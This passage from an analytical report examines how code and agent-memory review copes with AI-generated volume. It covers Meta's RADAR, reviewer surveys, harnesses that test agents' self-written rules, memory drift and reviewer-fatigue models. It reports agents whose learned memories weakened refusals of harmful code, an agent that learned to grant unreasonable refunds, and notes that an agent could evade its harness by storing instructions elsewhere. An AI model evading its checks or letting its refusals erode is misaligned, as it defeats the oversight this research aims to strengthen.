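Meta's figures suggest a heavier load. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), Adams, Banga and colleagues report that the number of significant lines in each diff landed by a person rose by 105.9% in a year. To land a diff is to add it to the shared codebase. Over the same year, diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the company attributes more than 80% of that growth to agents. If both figures describe the same diffs, then

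2.059 × 1.51 = 3.11,

so each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines. The definitions may not match, because the first figure covers only diffs that people landed, while the second may include those that software landed automatically. If the automatic ones are shorter, the true multiple is lower.

A reviewer who used to spend an hour a day on 300 lines would now have about 930. Reviewing them all in an hour would far exceed the rule of thumb of 500 lines an hour, and keeping the old pace would take about three hours. At Meta, the share of diffs that got a review within 24 hours dropped, and thousands were pending in some large groups. Meta doesn't publish the size of the drop, so nobody can compare it with Chen and Stratton's 56%.

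Meta responded by automating the review of some changes. Its system, RADAR, first excludes sensitive kinds of code, then uses a statistical model to score each change's risk, and finally has a language model read the change. Anything that fails a step goes to a person. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them.

RADAR also limits the rate of automatic changes. Many of these changes come from runbooks, prewritten prompts that each tell an agent to do one kind of job, such as deleting unused code. Before RADAR will land a runbook's diffs, the runbook must have few reversals, few rejections by people and no production incidents for 60 days. Each runbook then has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 diffs, depending on its record. Approved diffs wait for a set time before landing so that a person can still reject them. The daily caps keep a single runbook from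 flooding the codebase, but Meta doesn't base them on how much anyone can read.

Meta reversed RADAR-reviewed diffs at a third of the rate of other diffs, and the RADAR-reviewed diffs caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Meta gives RADAR the safest diffs, so these figures don't show that it reviews as well as people do. The paper describes how the risk score might flag the riskiest 10% of diffs and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the flagged group's rate, whoever reviewed them. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk diffs to people or to RADAR.

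A company could set similar caps on changes to its agents' memory, with higher limits for kinds of entry that have rarely caused trouble. But a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety for memory than for code. When a code change breaks a service, engineers trace the failure and reverse the change, but if a memory entry leads an agent to skip the payment tests for a month, the company may never record an incident.

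### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and Newman did the research as an intern there. The table shows how respondents compared their work now with their work before AI-assisted coding.

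| Experience of reviewers | More often, or harder | Less often, or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Changes that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| A less thorough review than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| An author who can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that is subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| A description that lacks needed context | 20% | 47% |

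The last row shows the opposite trend. Written descriptions have improved, presumably because agents write them, but authors have become worse at explaining the changes when a reviewer asks. One interviewee described asking an author why they hadn't done something differently and being told that the AI had just done it that way. Someone reviewing memory entries could likewise find a well-written justification but nobody who can answer a question about it.

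Only 9% of the people who received the survey gave usable answers, and frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to reply. The answers also depend on memories of how reviewing used to be. Still, 47% worried more about thoroughness, which doesn't fit well with the idea that reviewers at most firms have simply put more effort into reading. The two results could both be true if reviewers put in more hours but still fell short of their own standards.

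Only 18% of respondents at this company had used or seen a rule that blocks pull requests above a certain size or complexity. About six in ten of them, or 11% of all respondents, put it among their two most helpful measures. Among those who had used or seen more people or hours assigned to review, about a third did the same for that measure. Some respondents had seen only a few measures and so had little to choose from, which makes this comparison weak evidence that size limits help more.

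### AI as a reviewer

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review, and four-fifths of those used it at least half the time. Newman and colleagues found that people who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up (r = 0.16, p = 0.006), and that those who saw more AI-written comments did not report less.

AI review may help even if the people who use it report more difficulty than those who don't, because overloaded people have the most reason to try it. One interviewee built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Suppose a developer with five reviews a week doesn't use AI and rates the difficulty at 2 out of 5, while a colleague with 40 reviews would rate it at 5 without AI and 4 with it. AI helps the colleague, but in a survey the colleague would still report more difficulty than the developer who doesn't use it. Non-users are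 also a small group by now, and may do unusual work. To find out how much AI helps, a company would have to give it to some reviewers at random and not to others with a similar load.

AI could also improve reviews without shortening the queue. In the same survey, 78% thought it had made their reviews better, 4% thought it had made them worse, and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet 54% said that AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 46% worried at least that often that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The reviewers may be right that their reviews are better and faster, but programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were about as confident when the AI-written assertions were incorrect as when they were correct.

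Evidence on what AI reviewers find is less encouraging. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with AI help raised more minor issues but no more serious ones. If the same is true of memory changes, an AI reviewer might add remarks about wording to the queue without making a person more likely to catch a dangerous rule. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a finding that AI comments lead to changes less often than human comments do.

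Human reviewers can add knowledge of existing code outside the change. In Farrag's own study, 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests named such code, for example a function the agent should have reused. The true share is probably higher, because the name-matching software missed many names. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, although the increase was clearest between small and medium-sized ones. A human or AI reviewer who sees only the new entry in an agent's memory can't supply that kind of knowledge.

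### Delay is measured, missed defects mostly aren't

Industry surveys report similar delays, but the companies behind them usually sell something related. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 people sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, examined teams with high AI adoption using data from over 10,000 developers.

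| Evidence | Data or sponsor | Volume | Delay | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, November version | Jellyfish data; Stripe, Harvard and Schmidt Sciences funding | Pull requests +35.7% | Time to approval +56.1% | No significant change in bug reports |
| Adams and colleagues | Meta | About 3.1 times as many lines per developer, if definitions match | Fewer diffs reviewed within 24 hours | Incidents and reversals, for selected diffs |
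| Newman and colleagues | Three of four researchers at Microsoft | 60% see oversized changes more often | 56% find it harder to keep up | 40% see subtly incorrect code more often |
| LeadDev | CodeRabbit | Half report at least 25% more pull requests per developer | 38% report slower reviews, 25% faster | 22% track defects that escape |
| Faros AI | Its own customer data | Merged pull requests +98% | Review time +91% | Bug counts +9% |

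Nothing in the last column gives the share of defects that reviewers missed. Even the 22% of respondents whose organisations track escaped defects lack the number of defects reviewers caught, which they need to calculate the detection probability. If ten defects escape in a month, reviewers may have caught 90 out of 100 or two out of 12.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers more indirect evidence by comparing what happened to code from five coding agents and from human developers after popular open-source projects accepted it. The agents' changes had suspicious security patterns no more often than human changes, and didn't need more repair work per line. But the odds that a team later reversed a change ranged from half the human level for one agent to 1.31 times that level for another. A rate limit that suits one agent may therefore be too loose for another, even with the same reviewer.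 One agent's pull requests were about eight times as large as those of the other groups, which complicates the comparison.

The gap in measurement matters because companies can reduce delay by checking changes less carefully. In a simulation by Chen and Stratton, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if reviewing continues at its present pace, but by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff fears that managers will respond by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for approval time. Delay would then fall whether reviewers had become more efficient or had stopped reading the changes. A company that judged its reviews of an agent's memory by how quickly the queue emptied would have the same problem.

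### Support the reviewers or review less

Brian Houck, a researcher at the developer-analytics company DX, and Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, agree that people can't read everything agents produce, but they disagree about what to do instead. Both work for companies with an interest in the answer, since DX sells measurements of developers' work and Thoughtworks sells advice on how to organise it.

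Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that finding defects was never the only purpose of code review. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code, build shared ownership and teach junior developers how experienced ones think. In Houck's view, much of the overload comes from bad habits that AI made worse, and DX found that the median pull request had grown by 64%. Houck recommends that teams keep changes small, explain them, protect reviewers' time and leave routine checks to software. AI should flag risky changes, in this view, but not approve them on its own.

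Laycock wants the same benefits but asks why teams wait until a change is finished to get them. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026) proposes that developers design together before writing code and then write it in pairs. Automatic tests would check whatever a program can check. People would review only exceptional changes, such as those that cross a security boundary, could do wide damage or leave the team unsure. In Laycock's view, teams that simply replace the human reviewer with an AI would be automating a step without asking whether they need it.

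The data only partly support Houck's advice to keep changes small. In Chen and Stratton's figures, lines rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average pull request grew by only about 6%, yet approval took more than 50% longer. The number of changes was the bigger problem at those firms, and splitting them further would have done little to reduce the total amount to review. A size limit might help more at Meta, where diffs doubled in length. Protecting reviewers' time also has a drawback, which Houck acknowledges. Developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review, just under three hours of a 40-hour week, whereas the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours.

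The survey also shows that keeping human review doesn't guarantee the benefits Houck values. Respondents said by 62% to 19% that reviews now felt less like mentoring, but were divided, 43% to 38%, on whether reviews had become less useful for understanding the codebase. These results favour Laycock's view that compulsory pull requests are a poor way to keep people familiar with their own software.

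There is hardly any data yet on Laycock's alternative, and none of these studies compares teams that pair and design together with teams that rely on review. Practice is also moving the other way. In Newman and colleagues' table, 44% of respondents said that authors discuss designs in advance less often and 20% said more often, although their text gives 56% and 15%. Reviewing by exception requires someone to recognise the exceptions, and 68% of LeadDev's respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. Meta can review by exception because it has a risk model, automatic tests and a way to reverse bad changes quickly.

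People who review only exceptions may also gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge them. Chen and Stratton found that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Czerwonka and colleagues reported that reviewers' comments at Microsoft became more useful with each review of the same part of the codebase. If people gain that familiarity through routine reviews, removing those reviews would leave them less prepared for the rare change that matters. Houck notes that Meta's own team lists the loss of knowledge as a possible downside of RADAR.

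For an agent's memory, Houck's approach would mean fewer and shorter entries, each with a link to the session it came from, and reserved time to read them. Laycock's would move the decision into the session. When the developer says to skip the payment tests, the agent could ask whether that applies only today, and the developer could answer in a few seconds. But if the agent asked about every note, people would soon agree without thinking, so their attention would still limit how many notes they could check.

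## Tests of agents that revise their own rules and memory

Software can do some of this checking for people by testing each update an agent proposes and rejecting the harmful ones. Researchers have built several such tests, and others have let agents revise their memory unchecked to see what happens. Their results give a first idea of how often self-written updates are defective and which defects a person could find by reading the update.

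### How the self-healing harness works

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write its own rules, but separate software, the harness, selected which ones to keep. The agent couldn't edit the scores, the saved test sessions or the record of what the harness kept.

The harness loops through four steps called Detect, Notice, Heal and Validate. After each of the agent's turns, a scoring service rates from 0 to 1 how much of the task is done and how coherent the work is. The harness reacts if the score has gone ten turns without a real gain and has never reached 0.5, or if it drops more than 0.15 below its best value. A low score alone doesn't trigger it, because every long task scores low at the start. Once triggered, the harness checks the latest turn for a specific mistake, such as a call to the wrong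 tool, and posts a notice. The agent can open the notice, study the mistake and write a rule to prevent it from happening again.

The new rule takes effect straight away, but only on trial. To validate it, the harness reruns up to three saved sessions with the same kind of failure. It also reruns up to two protected cases, which are saved sessions in which at least some scores were good. If Δ is the score in the rerun minus the score in the original session, the harness keeps the rule when

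Δ ≥ 0.05 for the target score in at least one failed session, and

Δ > −0.05 for every score in every session it reran.

A drop of 0.05 or more anywhere leads to rejection, however much the rule helped with the original failure.

When the harness can't rerun a session, or the reruns are inconclusive, it uses a forward trial. It checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least five percentage points. This test is much weaker. It has no protected cases, so it can't reveal damage elsewhere. When there is no earlier record, the harness uses a failure rate of 100% as the baseline, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions.

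### Rules that fix one problem and cause another

The researchers compared agents with and without the harness in 16 matched pairs of runs, using four models on four sets of tasks. The tasks involved everyday apps such as email (AppWorld), command-line work (Terminal-Bench), and customer service for an airline and a shop (τ²-bench). Agents with the harness proposed 2,306 rules in 5,418 task attempts, or about 43 per 100 attempts. The rate in everyday use is probably lower, because these tasks were hard and the notices invited the agent to write rules.

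The harness kept 1,244 of the proposals. Tayebati and colleagues report the decisions that rested on reruns, and subtraction gives the rest.

| Basis of the decision | Kept | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of saved sessions | 420 | 383 |
| Forward trial | 824 | 679 |
| Total | 1,244 | 1,062 |

Of the 383 proposals that the harness rejected on reruns, 211 had fixed their target failure but damaged something that had worked before. The other 172 hadn't fixed anything. The paper's headline figure of 55% is a share of the rejected proposals, not of all proposals. The 211 make up 26% of the 803 proposals that had a conclusive rerun, and 9% of all proposals, most of which never had one. A third of the 631 rules that fixed their target failure caused damage elsewhere, which is a more useful figure for an organisation tempted to keep any rule that solves the problem at hand.

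That third could be too low, since each test included at most two protected cases, and the harness didn't pick them for their relevance to the rule. It could also be too high, because the harness compares each rerun with the original session instead of a fresh run without the rule. The original sessions were selected for their scores, bad ones for the failures and good ones for the protected cases. Agents perform differently from run to run, so rerunning these sessions without a new rule would tend to raise the bad scores and lower the good ones, and chance alone can make it look as if a rule fixed one case and broke another.

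It wouldn't take much luck. A test with five sessions and four scores in each makes 20 comparisons. If each had an independent 2% chance of an unlucky drop of 0.05, a third of perfectly harmless rules would fail:

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33.

Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that results near the margin may be chance and that they didn't measure whether reruns would give the same verdict. Some of the drops were large, up to 0.60 in task completion, but a single unlucky run can also produce a drop that large. Rerunning the same sessions without the rule would show whether the rule or chance caused the drops.

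The researchers didn't test whether a person could have spotted the harmful rules, but one of their examples suggests that it would be hard. An agent that keeps changing the wrong file proposes the rule "verify the target path before any destructive action". The harness would reject this rule if it lowered a protected score, perhaps because the extra checks used up the agent's turns. Most reviewers would approve it at once because it is sensible. The agents' active rules averaged 348 characters, or about 60 words, so a reviewer could read one in under half a minute but would learn nothing about its effect on other tasks.

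### What the harness gains and costs

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but only two of the gains, 0.022 and 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, were clearly larger than chance would produce. The researchers didn't test a version in which rules took lasting effect without validation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules and how much from writing rules at all.

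If self-written rules add two or three points, an agent loses very little when a rate limit makes it wait a day for a reviewer. Researchers have reported much larger gains in other systems that revise their notes, so this won't hold everywhere.

The harness made agents much slower. Tayebati and colleagues put the slowdown at roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but the times in their table work out to between 2 and almost 9 times. In the slowest case, an average attempt went from 20 seconds to 175. The delay arose mostly because the agent had to wait for its scores after every turn. Testing proposed entries overnight could avoid much of this delay, but the agent would then learn from a mistake a day later instead of a turn later. Spending across all the runs rose from $177 to $304, an increase of about ten cents for each rule kept, which is probably less than paying a person to read the rule.

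The design also relies on the agent not trying to evade it. An agent could defeat the harness by storing instructions elsewhere, or by writing a rule whose harm doesn't affect any of the scores. Deliberate tampering by outsiders would need separate defences.

### Seventy rules that had each passed

The harness tested rules one at a time, and in one run this didn't protect the agent from their combined effect. In the AppWorld run with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent with the harness scored 0.017 higher than the plain agent over the first quarter of the tasks. The lead then shrank steadily, and in the last quarter it scored 0.016 lower than the plain agent (p = 0.02 for the trend). Meanwhile, the average number of active rules, all of which had passed the harness's test, grew from 13 to 70, and the text the model processed each turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the plain agent's.

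Tayebati and colleagues offer two explanations that their data can't distinguish. Adding rules may leave the model less attention for each one, or rules that are each sound may conflict. To guard against such effects, the harness reruns the saved cases with all the active rules in place and raises an alarm if any score falls by 0.05. But this check covers only saved cases, whereas the decline was a small loss spread over many tasks. The agent may also look up different rules in the reruns than it would during real work.

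This is one of five runs that the researchers tracked over time. Three of the five trended upwards, and with five tests there is about a 10% chance of seeing at least one p-value this low by luck. On the same AppWorld tasks, another model went from 10 rules to 47 and outperformed its plain version throughout. The only other run with a downward trend started and ended with seven rules, so a growing rule set can't have been the cause there. Rules that were tested individually can evidently make an agent worse when combined, but nobody knows how often this happens.

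A reviewer who approves entries one by one faces the same problem, and could judge all 70 correctly but still approve a memory store that makes the agent worse. Raising the detection probability wouldn't help, because no single entry is defective, and a slower throttle would only delay the store's growth to 70 entries. It would make more sense to limit the number of active entries as well as new ones, and to run a fixed set of tasks occasionally with the memory on and off. If the agent does better without its memory, some entries need to be removed, even if a person approved them all.

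Conflicts between rules also take longer to find in a larger store. A person who checks each new rule against all the existing ones makes 12 comparisons for the 13th rule and 69 for the 70th, so the limit on new entries would have to fall as the store grows.

### Looking for cases where a rule shouldn't apply

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, developed an admission test that searches harder for side effects, called falsification-gated self-evolution. The agent has to state each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and which program can check the outcome. The system then runs the agent with and without the lesson on the same tasks, which is the control missing from the harness. By default, it uses three sets of tasks:

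- eight tasks on which the lesson ought to help, other than the one that prompted it;
- 16 tasks chosen to expose overreach, such as requests that look similar but call for different behaviour;
- 16 tasks that the agent already solves.

The system keeps a lesson if it raises the average score on the first set by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. If a lesson is useful but too broad, the system can narrow its conditions once and retest it.

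In one example of this narrowing, the agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event instead of creating a new one whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This rule raised scores on the intended kind of task by 10.4 points but failed on 3 of the 16 tasks that tested for overreach. It also applied when the user wanted a second event, a cancellation or only a different reminder. The narrower version applies only when exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. It raised scores by 7.6 points and failed on none of the 16 tasks.

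In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected almost as many, 101, that helped enough on their intended tasks but did too much harm elsewhere. On average, these 101 lessons failed on 22.8% of the tasks that tested for overreach. Tang and colleagues compared runs with and without each lesson, so this result supports the finding from the harness that a rule's success on the original problem is a poor guide to the damage it does elsewhere. The exact shares aren't comparable, because Tang's tests are designed to find such damage.

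In a separate analysis in the same paper, the researchers rated lessons by how clearly they stated when they applied. Broad, unconditional lessons did considerably more damage than specific ones. This is encouraging for human reviewers, because a person can see from the text that a lesson has no conditions, even if they can't predict which task it will spoil. For example, a reviewer could send back "Always edit the existing event" and ask whether it applies in every case.

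Of the lessons the system kept, 3.6% later lowered performance on other tasks. The researchers also removed parts of the test to see which mattered.

| Version of the test | Harmful lessons among those kept |
|---|---|
| Full test | 3.6% |
| Without narrowing | 4.4% |
| Without tasks the agent already solves | 8.1% |
| Without tasks that expose overreach | 10.6% |
| A language model's judgement instead of a checking program | 9.4% |

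The paper doesn't make clear whether the language model judged the wording of the lessons or the results of test runs. If it only read the lessons, the last row is especially relevant, because it would suggest how much worse reading them is than testing them.

A lesson can also pass all 16 overreach tasks and still have a failure rate well above 5%. A single failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson that runs once on each task has to pass every one. A lesson that fails 17% of the time would pass all 16 about once in 20 tries (0.83^16 = 0.05). Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence would take 59 tasks in a row without a failure. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter test that allows for this uncertainty, but their standard test uses the observed percentages.

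The method works only where a program can check the result. Harmful updates were rarest in mathematics and short programming exercises (2% to 3%) and most common in two tests of long-term conversational memory (12% to 13%). Most of the rates in this breakdown by task are well above the overall 3.6%, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. The ranking makes sense, because a program can check a sum more reliably than a note about what someone said last month. Unfortunately, coding agents' memories now consist largely of preferences, corrections and decisions, which are closer to such notes than to sums.

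### Notes lost in a rewrite

An agent can damage its memory by reorganising old entries as well as by adding new ones. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which a model rewrites all of its notes at each step. At step 60, the notes contained 18,282 tokens, roughly 14,000 words, and the agent's accuracy on AppWorld was 66.7%. One step later, the model had condensed them to 122 tokens, fewer than 100 words, and accuracy fell to 57.1%. Without any notes, accuracy was 63.7%.

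The researchers call this context collapse. They argue that it can happen whenever a model rewrites everything at once, but they give only this one example and no estimate of how often it happens. Consolidating an agent's memory store carries the same kind of risk, although products that offer consolidation may have safeguards.

A reviewer who saw the old and new lengths side by side would reject such a rewrite immediately. Software could catch it with even less effort, for example by holding any update that removes more than a fifth of the store until a person has looked at the deletions.

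Zhang and colleagues avoid full rewrites by keeping the agent's notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes a few additions or changes, and ordinary software merges them. In online tests on AppWorld, this system averaged 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4% for an agent without notes. It also differed from Dynamic Cheatsheet in other ways, so separate items may not explain the whole gain. Separate items also make updates easier for a person to review, because each update is a short list of changes.

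An agent that updates its memory one item at a time can still fill it with mistakes if it has no reliable way to tell whether it succeeded. When one such system labelled financial documents without correct answers to learn from, its notes lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

### A proposal against slow drift

Notes can also lose their original meaning gradually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one turns it into "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends wings with ghost pepper, one of the world's hottest chillies. Each rewrite changes so little that a reviewer who compares it only with the previous version could easily approve it.

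Their proposal is called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, or SSGM. It puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory that would do four things:

- reject a new entry if it contradicts a set of protected core facts;
- check where an entry came from and how old it is before the agent uses it;
- show each user or agent only the entries they have permission to see;
- keep an unalterable log of the original conversations, and regularly correct the working memory against it.

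The mathematical argument for the last measure is that periodic correction limits how much error can build up. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, the error after *T* rewrites can reach *T* × ε. If the system corrects the memory after every *N* rewrites, the error can reach only about *N* × ε, plus whatever the correction leaves behind. With an ε of 0.001, a thousand rewrites could add up to an error of 1, but correcting after every 50 would keep it near 0.05. The proof assumes that the correction works, which is hard to ensure because a model that misread a conversation the first time may misread it again.

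Lam and colleagues didn't build or test SSGM. They set out three hypotheses for others to test: that it would limit drift, that its access rules would reduce leaks between users, and that its contradiction checks would slow down writing to memory. They acknowledge that a strict contradiction check could stop an agent from learning a user's new address because it conflicts with the old one. The check would also miss "Skip the payment tests" unless that instruction contradicted a protected fact.

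Limiting the number of rewrites between comparisons with the source seems sound, though it is untested. The limit depends on how quickly errors build up, not on how fast people read. It also requires keeping the source, which some products delete long before the memory entry.

### Unsafe behaviour without a false entry

An agent can also become less safe while it learns to do its ordinary job. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this misevolution. They had a coding agent fix real software bugs for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the bug fixing, but only 54.4% with its saved strategies. The share it answered with working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

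These strategies came from legitimate work, so a reviewer who checked whether each one was true and useful would probably have had little reason to reject them. The experiment compared an empty memory with a full one, so it can't show whether particular strategies weakened the refusals or whether a longer prompt full of coding advice would have done so anyway. When the researchers then told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

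In a second experiment, an agent handled customer service requests for 100 rounds and kept a record of its actions and the ratings it received. Shao and colleagues tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. The experiment used only ten test requests and one simulated history, which is too little data for a reliable measurement.

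The anecdote still shows a problem for human review. The record that a customer asked for a refund, got it and gave a high rating was accurate, and the agent generalised falsely only when it used the record. A reviewer checking entries for truth would approve it, and limiting the number of entries would not help, because a single entry was enough to cause the error.

An admission test that measures only task performance would also miss the loss of refusals. The harness scored completed tasks, coherence and correct use of tools, so a memory that made the agent better at coding and more willing to write harmful code would pass. Tayebati and colleagues note that their design could also include safety scores. A company could keep a fixed set of requests that the agent should refuse and run them after each batch of updates. Fifty such requests would be enough to detect a drop in refusal rate like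 the coding agent's, from 99.4% to 54.4%.

### What automatic tests leave for people

Filtering with these tests would give the reviewer considerably fewer entries to check. The harness rejected 46% of proposals, and Tang and colleagues' system kept only 27% in the run described above. At those rates, a reviewer who would have faced 100 entries might get about 27 to 54.

The remaining entries would not be a random selection, though. A rerun would probably catch defects like the invented entries about the Redis database.

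| Entry | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "API tests require a local PostgreSQL instance." | Reject | The agent starts the wrong database and the tests still fail |
| "Skip the payment tests." | Keep | The tests that failed no longer run, so the score goes up |
| "Redis runs on port 6380." | Keep | The test runs on the laptop where this is true |
| "If old data breaks the tests, run FLUSHALL." | Keep | Wiping a test copy of the database harms nobody |
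| "Always restart Redis before a test." | Reject, if a protected case covers it | Restarting interrupts other work that needs the database |

The payment entry is the most worrying because it would do well on the test, making the original failure disappear without damaging anything the scores measure. A person with the source session open can see the word "today" within seconds. The last entry is easier for a program to check, because a program can run some of the tasks that depend on Redis, while a person would have to imagine them all.

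Programs should therefore check for side effects on other tasks, sudden losses of text and weakened refusals, which they are better at finding than people are. People should judge whether the user really said what an entry records, whether it was meant to last, and whether the agent should be allowed to do it at all. Rerunning tasks cannot confirm that a user prefers short answers or has given permission to delete old branches. Reviewers who don't have to guess at side effects can spend more of their time on each entry reading its source.

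The tests also produce evidence that a reviewer could use. The harness records the case, the score and the improvement that led it to keep each rule. Tang and colleagues' system stores every test task, the change in score on each one, and any later occasion on which the rule didn't have its expected effect. For a memory entry, the most useful attachments would probably be:

- the passage in the session that led to the entry;
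- the failure it was supposed to fix, with results with and without the entry;
- the number of other tasks tested, what they covered and what got worse;
- any conditions that the software added after a failed test;
- existing entries on the same subject.

Showing reviewers these facts would be better than showing a label such as "validated". Two-thirds of the rules that the harness kept had passed only the forward trial, and on Terminal-Bench, where reruns were impossible, it kept all 70 rules that the agents proposed. If every rule had the same label, a reviewer couldn't tell these rules from the ones that had survived reruns. A reviewer who read "Passed five sessions, none involving payments" would know to check how the rule affects payments. The evidence should come from the test software, not the agent's own account, because wrong explanations can make reviewers more confident.

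Filtering also makes the remaining defects rarer and so easier to miss. A reviewer with limited time could start with the entries that had only a forward trial, those that no program can check, and those that tell the agent to skip, delete or stop asking.

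## Models of a reviewer's capacity, with a worked limit

A person has limited time to review the memory updates that remain after automatic tests have removed some of an agent's proposals. A mathematical model can convert that time into a daily limit on updates, but only with an assumption about how quickly the reviewer gets worse at detecting problems as the workload grows. Researchers have made very different assumptions, and the choice can determine whether a model predicts any benefit from a limit.

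### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions, such as running a command or deploying code. Software called a guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, *r*, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends only on *ℓ*, the number of actions the person has already reviewed:

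*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

Suppose the reviewer's capacity, *C*, is 25. The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Reliability reaches 20% after 65 reviews and stays there.

With such a reviewer, sending every update for review can let more defects through than sending only some. Suppose an agent proposes 100 updates, 10 of them defective, and the guard flags 40 that include 8 of the defective ones. If the defects are evenly spaced, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches 7.6 of those 8 on average. Including the 2 that the guard missed, 2.4 defects get through. If all 100 updates go to the reviewer, the reviewer is tired for much of the list and catches only 5.6 of the 10, so 4.4 get through. The guard has to be better than chance for this to work, because a random 40 would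 contain only 4 defects on average, and 6.2 would get through.

Turan simulated this with 125 agent actions, 83 of them dangerous, and varied the guard's threshold to find the safest share to send.

| Reviewer's capacity *C* | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
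| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The percentages of dangerous actions are so high partly because Turan chose hard cases, which the guard judged poorly. Most agents' memory updates presumably contain a much smaller share of defects.

In this simulation, any action that isn't sent to the reviewer runs. A throttle on memory can keep unread updates out of the store, so reviewing fewer updates doesn't have to mean that more take effect unread. Memory updates can also wait a few hours, which gives software time to put the riskiest first. The order matters a great deal in Turan's formula, because each review tires the person only for the items that follow. With a capacity of 25 and all 83 dangerous actions at the top of the list, sending every action to the reviewer would let about 36% of the dangerous ones run, compared with 42% at the best threshold. No guard sorts that well, though, and a person who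 sees 125 items waiting may hurry from the start.

Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. The idea of a tiring reviewer came from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who trained software to divide cases between an AI and a person. Their simulated people improve as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a 1997 study in which people reading mammograms went from detecting 78% of abnormal cases to 66% over 100 readings. That is a drop of 12 percentage points in 100 readings, whereas Turan's reviewer loses 80 points in 40.

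The milder curve reverses the result of the example with 100 updates. If detection falls in a straight line from 78% to 66%, a reviewer who gets the guard's 40 updates lets 3.9 defects through in total, while one who gets all 100 lets 2.8 through. The later readings are slightly worse than the first, but still much better than not reading at all. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, dividing the work brought no advantage when the simulated person stayed accurate throughout.

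Turan says that the result follows from the assumed curve and proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. Even a small pilot would be useful. The formula also assumes that reviewers start out perfect, although the mammogram readers missed 22% of abnormal cases when they were fresh. It includes the number of items but not the time spent on them, so it predicts the same reliability whether a reviewer spends ten seconds or ten minutes on each item.

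### When updates arrive faster than people read them

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from time. Proper review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items per period, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewers' available time, unlike Turan's *C*, which is a number of items. If an agent proposes 80 updates a day that need three minutes each, and the reviewer has 60 minutes, the load is 240 minutes, or four times the capacity. Either three-quarters of the updates go unread or each gets an average of 45 seconds.

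Naito calls this limit an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites some evidence from patent offices. When examiners get a promotion that reduces their hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

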